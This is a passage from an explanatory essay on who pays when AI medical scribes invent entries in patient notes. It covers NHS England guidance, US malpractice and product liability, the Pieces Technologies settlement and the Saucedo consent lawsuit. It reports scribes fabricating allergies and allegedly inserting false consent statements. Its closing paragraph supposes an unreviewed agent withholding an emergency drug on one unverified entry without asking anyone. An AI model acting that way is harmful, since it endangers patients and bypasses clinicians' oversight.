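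Scribes that are not devices must still follow some safety rules in the English health service. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to meet one clinical safety standard and the hospital another. It also tells hospitals to have users approve any output before anyone acts on it. NHS England keeps a register of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The manufacturer of a scribe that is a device has further legal duties, including reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. These reports could reveal a pattern of false allergies that no single hospital would notice.

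If the patient sued in England, the hospital would probably be the main defendant. NHS England calls liability for AI products "largely uncharted", but says a hospital trust has a non-delegable duty of care, meaning it can't pass the duty on by hiring someone else. The trust may have to pay if nobody can establish which party was at fault, or if the supplier lacks enough insurance. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is why NHS England recommends contracts that set out each side's liability. In its July 2026 letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England repeats that health service organisations remain responsible for using these products safely.

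### Malpractice and advertising claims in the United States

An American patient would probably start with a malpractice claim against the doctor. The patient would have to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the professional standard and caused an injury as a result. According to WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, an article in a University of Washington law journal, using a scribe does not change who is responsible for the note. Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign it. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university's introduction to scribes, likewise makes the clinician who bills for the visit responsible for the note's accuracy.

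Using an AI scribe is unlikely to count as negligence in itself. *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake?* (Payerchin, 2026) describes scribes as close to standard equipment in primary care. The dispute would more likely be about whether a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the false allergy. If most doctors would have missed it too, the patient may lose, even though the entry was false and nobody disputes the injury.

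The patient could also sue the vendor, but American product-liability law varies by state, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. *Beyond human ears* explains that most scribes operate without specific oversight from the Food and Drug Administration, the American device regulator, because vendors present them as administrative tools.

State officials can also use consumer-protection law against a vendor. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any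 accuracy figures it advertises and to tell customers about potentially harmful uses of its products.

A rate that low is hard to demonstrate. Using the formula for a test with no failures:

3/n = 1/100,000, so n = 300,000

A company would need to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. The measured rate also depends on what the company counts as severe and whether an output is a sentence or a whole summary. Requiring vendors to publish these definitions would help hospitals compare products, but it would not compensate a patient.

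### Lawsuits so far

No court seems to have decided a case about harm from an entry a scribe invented. The closest lawsuit is about consent to recording. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, over its use of Abridge's scribe. He alleges that a clinic recorded his appointment without permission and that his notes falsely state that he agreed. According to KPBS (2025), the complaint claims that the software automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented".

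If the allegation is true, the language model could have made up the sentence, or the software could add it to every note. The recording should show whether anyone asked for consent, if a copy still exists. A false statement about consent would be especially serious because it would help the hospital in court. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and the note would look like proof that Saucedo had agreed.

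Saucedo found out about the recording only when he read his notes. He wants damages and a correction to his record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Patients of two other California health systems filed a similar lawsuit in April 2026. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* describes that case as concerning recording without consent, not the accuracy of the notes.

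Invented entries may cause harm despite the lack of decided cases. To bring a successful claim, a patient has to discover the entry, suffer an injury, connect the two and still be able to prove the connection. A hospital may also settle a strong claim privately.

### Should the doctor, the maker or the hospital pay?

Making the signing doctor answer for the note has advantages. The doctor was in the room and can correct a false statement before it spreads. If doctors faced no consequences, some would probably stop reading the drafts.

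A doctor who uses an AI scribe rarely gets enough feedback to learn from its fabrications. Suppose the scribe invents an allergy in 1 of every 10,000 visits. A doctor with 4,000 visits a year will receive one invented allergy about every two and a half years and may never find out. A vendor that handles 20 million visits a year will produce 2,000 a year. If only doctors pay for the harm, the vendor has little financial reason to fix the speech recogniser, and the doctors can't fix it themselves.

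Making the manufacturer pay gives an incentive to prevent errors to a company that can protect every patient with one change. The main weakness of this approach is that patients are more likely to notice an invented allergy than a missing one. If lawsuits mostly punish invented entries, developers may accept more omissions, which can be just as dangerous. Courts and regulators would need to look at both error rates.

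The **hospital** chooses the product, decides how long to keep the evidence, and controls how much time doctors have to check notes. It also has the money or insurance to pay a claim. A large hospital group can test the product properly, but a small practice has to rely on what the vendor tells it or on official tests as limited as Ontario's. It would be unfair if the vendor didn't have to pay for a misleading accuracy figure.

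The patient should not have to work out which component failed before receiving compensation. They should be able to claim the full amount from either the hospital or the vendor, leaving those two to divide the cost. The EU directive already applies this rule among manufacturers, and the trust's duty of care has a similar effect in England.

The parties should divide the cost according to where the false statement first appeared. If it was already in the transcript, the vendor should pay most of the cost and seek a contribution from the recogniser's maker. If the transcript was blank and the allergy first appeared in the draft, the fault lies in the vendor's writing stage. If the vendor deleted the evidence that would show where the statement first appeared, the vendor should bear the cost of the uncertainty. This rule would encourage vendors to keep at least the short audio clips behind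 allergies, drugs and doses.

The doctor should still bear part of the cost if the product offered a practical check and they ignored it. In the earlier made-up example, 10,000 consultations contained 501 statements of a penicillin allergy, one of them invented. Playing a ten-second clip for each would take:

501 × 10 seconds ≈ 84 minutes

For a doctor with 4,000 visits a year, that comes to about 33 minutes a year, which is reasonable to expect. But the doctor can do it only if the vendor has kept the clips and the hospital allows the time.

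An agent that saves notes and acts on them without review removes the signing doctor from this chain. Its operator chose to run it without a human check, so the operator should answer for errors that such a check would have caught. The liability directive also supports holding the agent's maker responsible, since courts must consider how other connected products can be expected to affect the agent. Speech recognisers' errors are now well known, so an agent could itself be defective if it withholds an emergency drug because of one unverified entry, without asking the patient or the staff.
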